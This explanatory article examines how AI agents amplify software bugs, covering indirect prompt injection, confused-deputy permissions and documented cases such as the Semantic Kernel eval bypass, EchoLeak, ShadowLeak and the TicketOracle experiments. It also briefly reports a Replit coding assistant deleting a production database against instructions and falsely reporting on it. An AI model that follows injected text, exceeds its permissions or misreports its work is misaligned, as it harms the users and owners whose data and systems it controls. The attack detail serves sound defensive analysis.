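# How AI agents amplify software vulnerabilities

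## What does it mean for an AI agent to amplify a software bug?

An AI agent amplifies a software bug when its presence lets an attacker do more damage with the bug than they could without the agent. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to choose and carry out actions over several steps. Companies use agents to write code, sort email and answer customers. The tools are ordinary programs, so they contain bugs, some of which let people do things they have no permission to do. Security engineers call such bugs vulnerabilities, and publicly recorded ones have a number in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

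This topic combines research on web and software security with research on attacks against language models, two fields that developed mostly separately. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, points out that systems built on language models inherit the threats of common software and add new ones. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier surveys tend to treat the model as the final target, when attackers often use it to reach an older and more familiar component, such as a database.

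### One ticket, from text to refund

Take an online shop whose AI support agent reads customer tickets, searches the order database, issues refunds and sends email. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and gives an order number.

The ticket system stores the message as text. A controlling program, which is ordinary code separate from the model, combines the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the ticket into one longer text and passes it to the model. The model can only produce more text, so it cannot access the database directly. Some of that text takes the form of a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, here "search orders" and the order number. The controlling program recognises the format, runs the search and appends the result to the text. The model might next output a refund call for $38, which moves no money until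 the payment software executes it, and then an email call with an apology.

Many agents connect to tools and data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP servers are the programs on the tool side of that connection. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, calls them the "critical connection point" between AI assistants and external systems.

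The database query, the payment and the outgoing email are all sinks, places in a program where input takes effect. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyzes agents with an old method that traces how input reaches sinks. In this method, an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The ticket is the source here. Lecture slides from UT Austin add that the influence can come from an accident, such as a stale file, just as easily as from an attacker.

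Suppose the search tool's programmer built the database query by pasting the search text into a command in SQL, the language that most such databases use. Search text that itself contains SQL can then change the command. This bug is called SQL injection, and it is nearly 30 years old. It can expose or alter a whole database, and in bad cases it lets the attacker run programs on the database server, which is called remote code execution. The connecting software can have flaws this serious too. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* lists CVE-2025-6514, a remote code execution flaw in core MCP infrastructure with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

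### Instructions and data in one stream

The bug in the search tool is one half of the trouble. The other half is that whoever writes the ticket may be able to steer the agent. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, call it direct when the person using the application types it in, and indirect when it arrives in third-party content such as a search result. The support agent works for the shop and reads tickets as content, so a hostile ticket counts as indirect injection, and anyone who can open a ticket can try it. (If the customer chatted with the agent live, the same words would count as direct.)

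In the direct form of the attack, which came first, the attacker was the user. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, showed that simple handwritten inputs could make GPT-3 abandon its assigned task or reveal its instructions, but the application around the model usually had little power to do harm. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could plant instructions in material that a model would later retrieve, without ever talking to the model. They demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications of their own. They found that retrieved text could work like a program and determine which other software the application called, and they expected the risk to grow as systems became more autonomous.

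It works because a language model receives everything, including the shop's instructions, the ticket and the search results, as one sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments it processes). Developers add special tags to record whether each part came from the system's developer, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. But the tags are also input for the model to weigh, and nothing forces it to give them more weight than the words around them.

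Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the tags matter. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for each role and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the network's internal activations, which tag surrounded a given token. Since the words never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. The classifier gave the model's reasoning an average score of 85% for the reasoning role with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text. The score therefore depended almost entirely on the style of the writing. The case closest to the support agent is text that sounds like a user but sits inside a tool's tags. For such text, the classifier scored the tool role below 20% in each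 model they compared, whereas effective tags would have produced a score close to 100%. A classifier like this shows what information the activations carry, but doesn't quite prove how the network uses it. Still, Ye and colleagues also found that injections succeeded far more often where the measured confusion was high.

Databases had a similar problem, which parameterised queries solve. The programmer sends the command and the customer's text separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same fix for models, because a model has no internal distinction between instructions and data for a fix to enforce. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise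 describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice, but not a hard boundary.

Developers can train the model to rank the sources of its instructions. Wallace and colleagues compared language models in 2024 to a computer that runs every program with the operating system's full privileges. They proposed ranking the developer's message above the user's, and the user's above anything from a tool. They generated examples of conflicting instructions and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked ones. Resistance to attempts to extract the developer's instructions improved by 63%, but the model also refused some harmless requests. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *IH-Challenge*, raising GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%.

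That is a real gain, but it leaves 5.9%. If, for illustration, each hostile ticket had an independent 5.9% chance of working, someone who sent twenty would have about a 70% chance of at least one success. Training makes a bad request less likely, but a refund tool whose code rejects any amount over $50 will block a $500 refund on every attempt, whatever the model produces, as long as the check itself has no bug. The check would still allow a fraudulent refund of $49. OpenAI does not claim that training will eliminate the remaining risk. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and The Decoder reports that it calls deterministic guarantees against it "challenging".

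Some evidence suggests that the single stream is a design choice and could change. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes models that receive the developer's instructions and the user's input through separate channels and answer in a third. The paper compares ordinary and separated versions of two small models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, trained on the same data. The separated versions resisted injection better without any training on attacks. It is unclear whether this carries over to the much larger models behind commercial agents, which have dozens of tools returning text.

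Separation would also be harder to define than the database comparison suggests, because a ticket is supposed to contain a request. "Please refund my lamp" is third-party text, and the agent's purpose is to act on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a realistic policy has to find the new instructions inside the data and then decide which of them to follow. Even perfect separation would not stop hostile data from doing harm as an argument to a tool. If a customer writes SQL where the order number should go and the agent searches for it, the buggy search tool fails exactly as before, even though the agent has followed its instructions.

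### Compared with what?

An agent amplifies a bug when it lets an attacker do more with that bug than the same attacker could do without the agent. Before the shop added its agent, only employees could use the order search, and only from inside the company's network. An outsider who knew about the SQL flaw had no obvious way to send text to the search. Now the agent can pass text from a ticket to the search tool as an argument, so an outsider can exploit the same unchanged code to get every customer's address.

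David C sets an upper bound on what an attacker could do through the agent by assuming the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. The amplification is what the attacker can do through the agent minus what they could do anyway. If the shop also has a public search form with the same flaw, the attacker can already get at the database and the agent adds almost nothing. Amplification could even be negative, for instance if the model reduces every ticket to an order number before it searches and so drops the hostile part.

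The "no agent" baseline also needs to be chosen carefully. If the agent replaced a human clerk, it should be compared with that clerk, who might also have pasted a customer's text into the search box. Fraudsters have also always tried to talk clerks into giving refunds. OpenAI draws on this similarity between agents and support staff. Companies expect customers to mislead their staff now and then, so they use software to cap the refunds that any one employee can give. Some of the damage that people blame on agents comes from risks that already existed with human clerks, and it shouldn't count as amplification.

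Once the baseline is settled, there are five ways for the damage to exceed it.

- The attacker reaches more bugs. The SQL flaw sat behind the company's login, and a ticket now leads to it, as well as to any flaw in the refund and email tools.
- The attacker borrows more authority. A customer cannot issue refunds, but the agent can, so the customer only has to steer the agent. A program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its own permissions is a confused deputy, and David C thinks language models are "inherently confusable" ones.
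- The attack affects more systems. If a vendor runs the same agent for 2,000 shops, a ticket that works at one of them will probably work at many others.
- It goes faster. A clerk may get suspicious at the third odd refund of the afternoon. An agent can work through hundreds of tickets overnight with nobody watching.
- It lasts longer. If the agent keeps notes on customers for future tickets, an injected instruction can stay in those notes after the shop closes the original ticket. Greshake and colleagues anticipated this in 2023, when they described injections that copy themselves into a model's memory.

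These don't all need the same evidence. Reading a single agent's configuration is enough to establish its reach and authority, but the number of affected systems, the speed and the persistence depend on how widely companies deploy the agent and how closely they watch it. Singh and colleagues match each of OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications to the most similar weaknesses in web security, and pair prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks. This mapping helps people recognise old weaknesses in new places, but measuring how much worse an agent makes them requires the comparison above.

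### Hijacked agents, attackers' agents and accidents

News reports of "AI attacks" mix together three situations. In one, an outsider hijacks somebody else's agent, which then follows the attacker's instructions with its owner's permissions. The hostile ticket is an example. In EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a documented case, one email made Microsoft Copilot send out files, according to the UT Austin slides. Better resistance to prompt injection and tighter permissions both help here.

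It is hard to say how common hijacking is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's August 2026 list ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although recorded incidents are relatively few. Help Net Security attributes most agent security failures to prompt injection in its headline, but the figure in the article is that OWASP ties prompt injection to six of its ten categories of agent risk. That figure doesn't measure how many incidents fall into each category. OWASP's ranking is best read as practitioners' judgement of where the danger lies.

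An attacker can also run their own agent. Help Net Security describes hackerbot-claw, an autonomous bot that in February 2026 exploited misconfigured build systems in open-source projects and then planted backdoors in a widely used package, with no human direction after its launch. Such a bot can attack a victim that has no agent at all. If it probes the shop's web server, repairing the server would help, but training the shop's support agent to ignore suspicious tickets would not. The baseline for measuring amplification also changes to the same attacker working by hand or with older tools. The bot starts with no borrowed authority, only the permissions its operator already held, and it has to steal any others.

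An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker. In 2025 a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, made up thousands of records and falsely reported that the deletion was irreversible. In the shop example, an agent might misread the returns policy and refund every open ticket. This is not strictly amplification, because there is no attacker whose power could grow. It is still relevant because, as OWASP argues in a report covered by Help Net Security, the permissions that made the Replit accident possible are the same ones an attacker would use through prompt injection. A refund cap would limit the shop's loss from either an accident or an attack.

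## How does a sentence become a software exploit?

The flawed order search in the shop example is invented, but Microsoft's security researchers found a very similar flaw, CVE-2026-26030, in Semantic Kernel, the company's open-source framework for building agents. A framework supplies the controlling program between a model and its tools, so developers don't have to write it themselves. A bug in the framework affects every agent that uses the faulty component. With this flaw, a single prompt to an agent could start a program of the attacker's choice on the machine running that agent.

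### From "Paris" to Python

To demonstrate the flaw, the researchers built an agent that finds hotels. They kept the hotel records in an in-memory vector store, a temporary database that stores each record with a list of numbers representing its meaning. They gave the agent a search tool with one parameter, the city. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model outputs a tool call with "Paris" as the city. The tool filters out hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest by how closely they match the request.

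The bug was in how Semantic Kernel discarded records that didn't match the requested city. The simplest method would be to compare each record's city with the one in the tool call. Semantic Kernel instead wrote a one-line Python function as text, roughly "keep this record if its city is 'Paris'", and passed it to eval, a Python command that runs text as code. It inserted the model's value between the quotation marks unchanged.

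This works with "Paris". But if the value contains a quotation mark, Python treats that mark as the end of the city's name and reads the rest of the value as part of the function. As in SQL injection, an attacker who gets the model to output a suitable "city" can therefore insert code, in this case Python, which eval will run.

The model only fills in one text field, as it does for every hotel search, and its tool call is correctly formatted. Microsoft stresses that the model behaved as designed and places the fault in how the framework and its tools trusted the value.

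### Why the blocklist failed

The framework's developers had anticipated the danger. Before running a filter, Semantic Kernel parsed it into a syntax tree, a map of the code's parts, and rejected anything other than a lambda, which is a function consisting of a single expression. It then checked the tree against a list of dangerous names, such as those of commands that open files or run text as code. Finally, it ran the filter with Python's built-in functions removed.

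The researchers got past all of these defenses with one value. Their code sat inside a valid lambda, so it had the required shape, and it used names that the developers had left off the list of forbidden names. Removing the built-in functions didn't stop it, because Python links every value to its class and every class to others, and code can follow those links to the machinery that loads new modules. The validator also checked for forbidden names in only two kinds of syntax, and Python has another way to write the same thing, though the attack didn't need this gap.

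Adding the missing names to the blocklist would have stopped that particular attack. But a blocklist has to cover every dangerous route in advance, and Python is flexible enough that nobody can be confident of having listed them all. A hotel filter only needs to compare a field with a value, and perhaps combine a few such comparisons, so the operations it legitimately needs are much easier to list.

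Microsoft's fix relies mostly on allowlists. The repaired validator permits only certain kinds of syntax, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values. A filter can call only functions listed as safe, and the only bare name it can contain is the lambda's parameter, which stands for the record being examined. The fix also keeps a blocklist of attributes that lead into Python's class hierarchy, but an attack now has to get through the three allowlists as well.

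### Who could have used it

To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed a way to influence the agent's input through prompt injection, and the agent's search tool had to use the in-memory store with its default filter. The flaw affects versions of the Python package before 1.39.4, and upgrading removes it without any change to the agent's design.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The score measures how bad an attack on an exposed machine could be, not how many machines are exposed. Few may be, since MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) recommends avoiding the in-memory store in production as a workaround, which suggests that the store suits prototypes better than live services. Microsoft's evidence is a demonstration in which the researchers made their own agent open the calculator. The company gives customers search queries for finding signs of past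 exploitation but describes no victims.

As with the shop's order search, the agent adds little risk if a public search box already passes input to the same filter. It adds more if it also reads hotel descriptions, because an attacker without access to the search can then plant instructions in a description and wait for the agent to read them.

Microsoft concludes from the case that developers must treat any tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled input. This rule is easy to break because such a value looks internal. It arrives in the right format, from a model the developer chose, through the framework's own code, but its content may come from anyone whose text the model has read. In this case the parameter was a search term, but in CVE-2026-25592, a companion flaw in the same framework, it was a file path on the host machine.

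### The same route to other sinks

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) calls this pattern an LLM-mediated web attack. The attacker's input enters an application that contains a language model, the model transforms it, and the result reaches a sink that web developers have known about for years. The paper describes eight variants, five of which are in the table.

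| Weakness | What the attacker controls | What the model produces | Sink that acts on it | Basis in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A chat message, or a record in the database | A database query | The database, which runs the query | Documented |
| Cross-site scripting | A prompt that contains disguised web code | HTML with a script inside | The user's browser, which runs the script as part of the page | Documented |
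| Template injection | A chat message | Text that contains template expressions | The template engine, which evaluates expressions while it builds a page | Documented |
| Command injection | A file in a code repository | A tool call with an extra command attached | An MCP server that passes the call to the operating system | Documented |
| Server-side request forgery | A chat message, or a stored review | A tool call with an internal web address | The server's tool for fetching web addresses | Constructed, then tested |

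"Documented" means that earlier research or a public report describes the exploit. A fifth documented case involves a chatbot that looked up orders by number without checking who was asking. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, so an outsider could ask for one order after another, and the chatbot returned other customers' email addresses and shipping details. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed the other three variants by analogy. These are server-side request forgery, an attack on XML parsers, and an attack in which a malicious web page makes the victim's browser write false information into an agent's memory.

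The command injection case shows most clearly how an agent extends what an attacker can do. Snyk Labs, a security research group, found the flaw (CVE-2025-5277) in an MCP server that runs commands for Amazon's cloud services. Such servers often run on a developer's computer, where an outsider can't connect to them. But the outsider can put a file with hidden instructions into a code repository. If the developer's coding assistant reads that file, it can respond to a harmless request to list cloud storage with a tool call that has the attacker's command added to the end. The server then runs both commands with its permissions, which may include access to the developer's cloud credentials.

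In the SQL case, unlike the hotel search, the model writes the entire command. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian take this case from a 2025 study of "prompt-to-SQL" injection by Pedro and colleagues. In the applications attacked in that study, a framework called LangChain inserted the user's question into a template, had the model complete it with a SQL query, then extracted the query and ran it. The chatbot's database account could read every table and run any kind of statement. An attacker could therefore ask in plain English for everything in the table of users, and the model would translate the request into a valid query.

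Parameterised queries, the standard fix for SQL injection, prevent an inserted value from changing a query the programmer wrote. They are still necessary wherever a program inserts values into a fixed query, but they don't solve the problem when the model writes the query itself. For that case, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend limiting the query, for example with a read-only database account and a list of permitted tables. Pedro and colleagues found that written instructions against deleting or changing data did not reliably stop the model from doing so.

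In an indirect version, the attacker adds a record to a database of job postings without touching the query. The record contains an instruction for the model to answer that there are no postings, and anyone who later asks the chatbot about jobs may get that answer. The database returns exactly the records the query requested, and the sink that matters is the point where the model reads them.

### The TicketOracle experiment

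Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested server-side request forgery. In this attack, an outsider gets a server to send a request to an address that the server can reach and the outsider can't. The attack is dangerous when an internal service has no password and relies on being unreachable from outside.

The researchers built a concert website called TicketOracle, with an assistant that answers questions about events. The assistant has one tool, which fetches a web address and returns the contents. An administrative service on the same machine can list and delete users. It accepts requests only from that machine, but the assistant's tool runs there too. The researchers deliberately left the site vulnerable by not checking which addresses the tool fetches.

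In four of the five scenarios, the attacker chats with the assistant and supplies the address to fetch. The goals are to check whether a particular network port is open, obtain private user records, make an administrative change such as deleting a user, and make such a change through an address that returns an empty reply. In the fifth, the attacker posts a concert review with hidden instructions, and the attack begins when an innocent user asks what people thought of the concert.

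The researchers ran each scenario ten times per model in April 2026. They also tried a "hardened" version, whose system prompt lists the permitted addresses and tells the model to refuse all others. The hardened prompt blocked all four direct attacks on every model. The table shows how many of the ten attempts succeeded in the other cases.

| Model | Port probe | Data leak | Admin change | Admin change, empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, hardened prompt |
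|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application and its bug were the same in every row, so the choice of model alone accounted for success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Whether a model refused a request also didn't depend on how much harm the request would do. GPT-oss never leaked the user records, yet it carried out the administrative change ten times out of ten. A developer who tested only for data leaks would have concluded that this model was safe.

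The individual scores are less reliable. All ten attempts took place in one conversation, so the model's earlier responses were in its context each time. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave long explanations at first but had shortened its refusals almost to single words by the end. A score of 10 or 0 may therefore be closer to one observation than to ten. Even ten independent failures would not rule out an attack that sometimes works, since one that succeeds a quarter of the time still fails ten times in a row in about 6% of cases. The researchers also did not tune their prompts against the models that refused. They mention that simple phrases like "ignore previous instructions" no longer worked reliably on the newer models, but a determined attacker would try others.

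In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the assistant also repeated the result to the user. If the assistant deleted a user but didn't say so, the attempt would count as a failure, so the scores may understate the damage.

Llama's score rose from 6 to 10 under the hardened prompt, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian say that the hardening "amplified" the attack. However, they also rewrote the planted review for the hardened version, adding a fake notice that the list of permitted addresses had grown. The stronger review could explain the increase by itself. The result does show that a list of permitted addresses in a prompt can fail completely, because the model that has to enforce it also reads the attacker's text. The same list in the fetching tool's code would have rejected the internal address each time.

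TicketOracle also doesn't show how common such applications are, because it was deliberately made vulnerable. But a similar design has appeared in a real project. In a later post in its series on agent frameworks, Microsoft (2026) describes a flaw in AutoGen Studio, another of its tools for building agents. An agent that browsed a malicious page could reach a privileged service on its own machine, which led to remote code execution. Microsoft fixed the flaw during development, and the faulty part never appeared in a release on Python's main package index.

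### Counting flaws in real frameworks

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) searched existing software for routes like these using a tool called LLMSmith, which reads a framework's source code and traces chains of function calls from the functions app developers use to those that execute code. They then checked by hand or with prompts whether an attacker could exploit each chain. They found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one let an attacker read and write arbitrary files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20.

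The researchers also tested 51 live applications, chosen because they looked vulnerable, and broke into 17 of them. A third is a high rate, but it doesn't apply to applications in general because of how these were chosen. The failures had mundane causes too, since random variation in the model's answers, isolated processes and missing network access can all block an attack.

Many of these flaws came from features that worked as intended. One LangChain component answers questions about a table of data by having the model write Python, which the framework then executes. Unlike the hotel search, which was supposed to accept only a city and ran code by mistake, this component was designed to run code. The mistake was running it without protection on the same server as everything else.

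*Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Check Point Research disclosed 11 more such flaws at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. They were spread across six frameworks, including LangChain and Google's Agent Development Kit, and included old types, such as server-side request forgery and file paths that lead outside the permitted folder. According to Callahan, Google at first refused to call its flaw a bug.

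### EchoLeak, where the sink is an image

An attacker doesn't need to run code if the sink can send data out. The last step in exploiting EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was a chat window loading a picture. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how it worked.

The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like an ordinary business request but contains instructions for Copilot, which can read the employee's mail and files. The instructions take effect only when the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. Copilot's answer then includes an image whose web address contains confidential details from that material. The employee clicks nothing and sees at most a broken picture, but the employee's software fetches the image automatically,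 which sends the address and the details in it to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had three defences against the attack. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email's wording seemed harmless enough to pass. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the most common way of writing them, and the attackers used another. The chat window loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The link filter failed for much the same reason as Semantic Kernel's blocklist, because neither covered every form of what it was meant to block.

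Senders have long put images in emails to find out when somebody opens a message. But a sender can only write an image address that contains what they already know. Copilot could read the confidential material and write an address that included it.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. That fairly describes what the technique could do, but it was researchers who carried it out. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. The flaw's severity is also somewhat uncertain, because Microsoft scored it 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

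The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related attack that worked when a user had connected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages, put them in a web address, and visit it. The agent visited the address from the provider's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers and browsers might have seen nothing. ShadowLeak was also a research finding, and the flaw was fixed in August 2025.

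### Is this only the old failure to validate input?

Many security engineers would say that nothing here is new, because programs have always gone wrong when they treat data as instructions, and the remedy has always been to check the data. David C describes SQL injection in these terms in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, and names cross-site scripting as another case of the same problem. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian agree that the model usually doesn't create the vulnerability. The official classification of the hotel search flaw also fits this view. OpenCVE files it under the general entry for code injection, even though MITRE's catalogue of weakness types now has a separate entry for prompt injection, as Singh and colleagues note.

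For *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components for AI systems. Five researchers examined them and found 41, or 1.4%, that an attacker could exploit only with a model's involvement. That number may be somewhat low because they left out unclear cases. The others include a flaw in a popular AI library that runs hidden code when somebody opens a malicious model file, before the model has generated any text. Counting every bug in AI software as evidence of a new kind of danger would therefore greatly overstate that danger.

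Those 41 do look different from the rest. In 20 of them, the model generates code or an expression that the software then runs. Seven involve generated database queries, seven involve tool calls, and seven arise when software displays or parses the model's output. Injection and execution weaknesses make up 65.9% of the 41, whereas the other flaws in AI software resemble those in any software. Slightly more than half of the 41 are rated "critical". Ma and colleagues report that this is a much larger share than in their comparison groups, but the exact gap is unclear because their abstract and main text give different figures for it.

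They also tested whether AI repair tools could fix the flaws. Across 20 combinations of repair tool and model, the success rate was on average 10.8% lower than for conventional vulnerabilities. This may mean that the problem is more than a forgotten input check, which the tools should repair about as well as other ordinary bugs. Most of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both, so the tools often blocked the attack by breaking the feature, or kept the feature and left the flaw. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only 41 flaws and some categories had just three or four.

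Validation works well for the hotel search, because a city name has a simple form and any sensible check would reject Python code. It works less well for prompt-to-SQL. A query that lists all users is valid SQL, and whether the database should run it depends on who is asking. In EchoLeak, an image with a long web address is also normal for a chat window to display. The address was dangerous because of where its contents came from and where they were going, which nobody can tell from its form.

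Checking the incoming text is even harder. A filter on an ordinary web form can look for the symbols that SQL or Python would need, but someone attacking an agent can write in plain English and have the model generate those symbols. Liu and colleagues point out that many different prompts can lead to the same malicious code, so no filter on prompts can cover them all.

The sinks and the reasons to distrust their input are old, but free-form text now reaches them through a component whose output developers tend to trust. David C includes that trust in his definition of prompt injection, in which developers mix their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the model's response as though a robust boundary had separated the two. Semantic Kernel's developers were more careful and checked the model's output, but they checked it against a list of dangerous values. For a city, they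 could have used a list of expected values instead. No such list exists for a tool meant to run whatever code the model writes, so developers can only restrict what that code can reach.

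## Why does a bug do more damage when an agent holds the permissions?

Code that an attacker controls can do only what its permissions allow, so the same bug can be trivial in one program and disastrous in another. Agents tend to hold broad permissions because they do many jobs for many people. Security engineers saw this problem long before language models, when a compiler that had permission to write to a company's billing records destroyed them.

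### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. (Hardy calls it a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed.) Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used, in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

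The billing records were in SYSX too. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

It isn't obvious which part was at fault. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody granted the licence, which made the code wrong without changing a line of it. Checking file names inside the compiler wouldn't have helped much, because banning the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and banning all of SYSX would block people with a legitimate reason to write there.

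Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler acted with authority from two sources. It was supposed to write the debugging output with the customer's authority and the statistics with its own, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it meant to use. He calls a program in this position a confused deputy. The engineers first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two, and some permissions had nothing to do with files.

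Hardy preferred a design based on capabilities. A capability is a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, so they could not make the compiler write debugging output there.

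### Standing authority and passed-on authority

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority. A program with ambient authority only has to name an object and an action, and the system checks whether that program may perform the action, regardless of whose request it is serving. With delegated authority, the requester supplies permission for the request, and the program uses only that permission.

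The online shop's support agent has ambient authority if it connects to the order database with the shop's credentials, which cover every order. A customer who sends a ticket with someone else's order number may then get that person's address. The order-lookup chatbot described earlier has the same weakness.

With delegated authority, the shop's software would attach the customer's own login to the search, and the database would return only that customer's orders, whatever number the model supplied. The SQL injection bug would still be in the search tool, but injected SQL could reach only that customer's records instead of everyone's.

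Refunds are harder because customers don't have permission to issue them, so the agent has to use the shop's authority. The shop can still limit that authority to refunding the order in the ticket, up to the price paid, an approach engineers call least privilege.

The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant, FailMed AI, to show where a limit on an agent's access belongs. The model could call a tool that took a patient number and returned that patient's records. The researchers logged in as patient 1, asked for patient 2's history and got it. They then added a sentence to the system prompt restricting the assistant to the logged-in patient. The same request now failed, but it worked again after they hid an instruction in a web page of invented study data and gave the page to the assistant.

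Finally, the researchers changed the tool so that it checked the requested patient number against the user's login session. The hidden instruction then failed even with the original, weaker prompt. They also showed a simpler repair, in which the tool takes the patient number from the session instead of from the model. They tested only one small model from 2024 on a deliberately faulty application, so their results can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed. The repair should still work with other models because the check is in the tool's code, like the shop's refund cap.

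### The Instagram account takeovers

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through a support tool that could start a password reset for any account. The most reliable description comes from legal notices that Instagram's owner, Meta, sent to state attorneys general. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the tool, High Touch Support, as an AI-assisted system for people who can't get into their accounts. Users could ask it to send a password reset link to their email address, among other things.

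The system should have checked that address against the one on file for the account and rejected the request if they didn't match. Because of a bug in this check, it sent the link even to addresses with no connection to the account. The recipient could then choose a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

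This case is similar to that of Hardy's compiler. The tool needed wide authority over user accounts because anyone may forget a password. The attacker had no rights over the victim's account but could name it to the tool, just as the Tymshare customer could name the billing file to the compiler. The email check was supposed to confirm that the request came from the account's owner, and without it the tool acted on whatever account the attacker named.

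In a separate filing, which appears in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta dated the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, and put the number of people affected at 20,225, including 30 in Maine. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) suggests that the first unauthorized access may have happened more than six weeks before the discovery, based on the April date. The flaw may be somewhat older. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, relays a claim from Telegram messages that it had existed for several months, though Meta only announced the assistant in March.

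The true number of stolen accounts is probably below 20,225. In the Nebraska letter, Meta counts 37 Nebraska users whose passwords somebody reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorized person had "likely" entered. It calls 37 an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from owners recovering their own accounts. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta also describes the overall total as an upper bound. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, writes "at least 20,225", but "at most" is correct if Meta counted the total as it counted Nebraska's users.

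Meta says it doesn't know what personal information, if any, the intruders looked at. They could have accessed direct messages, birth dates, phone numbers and linked services.

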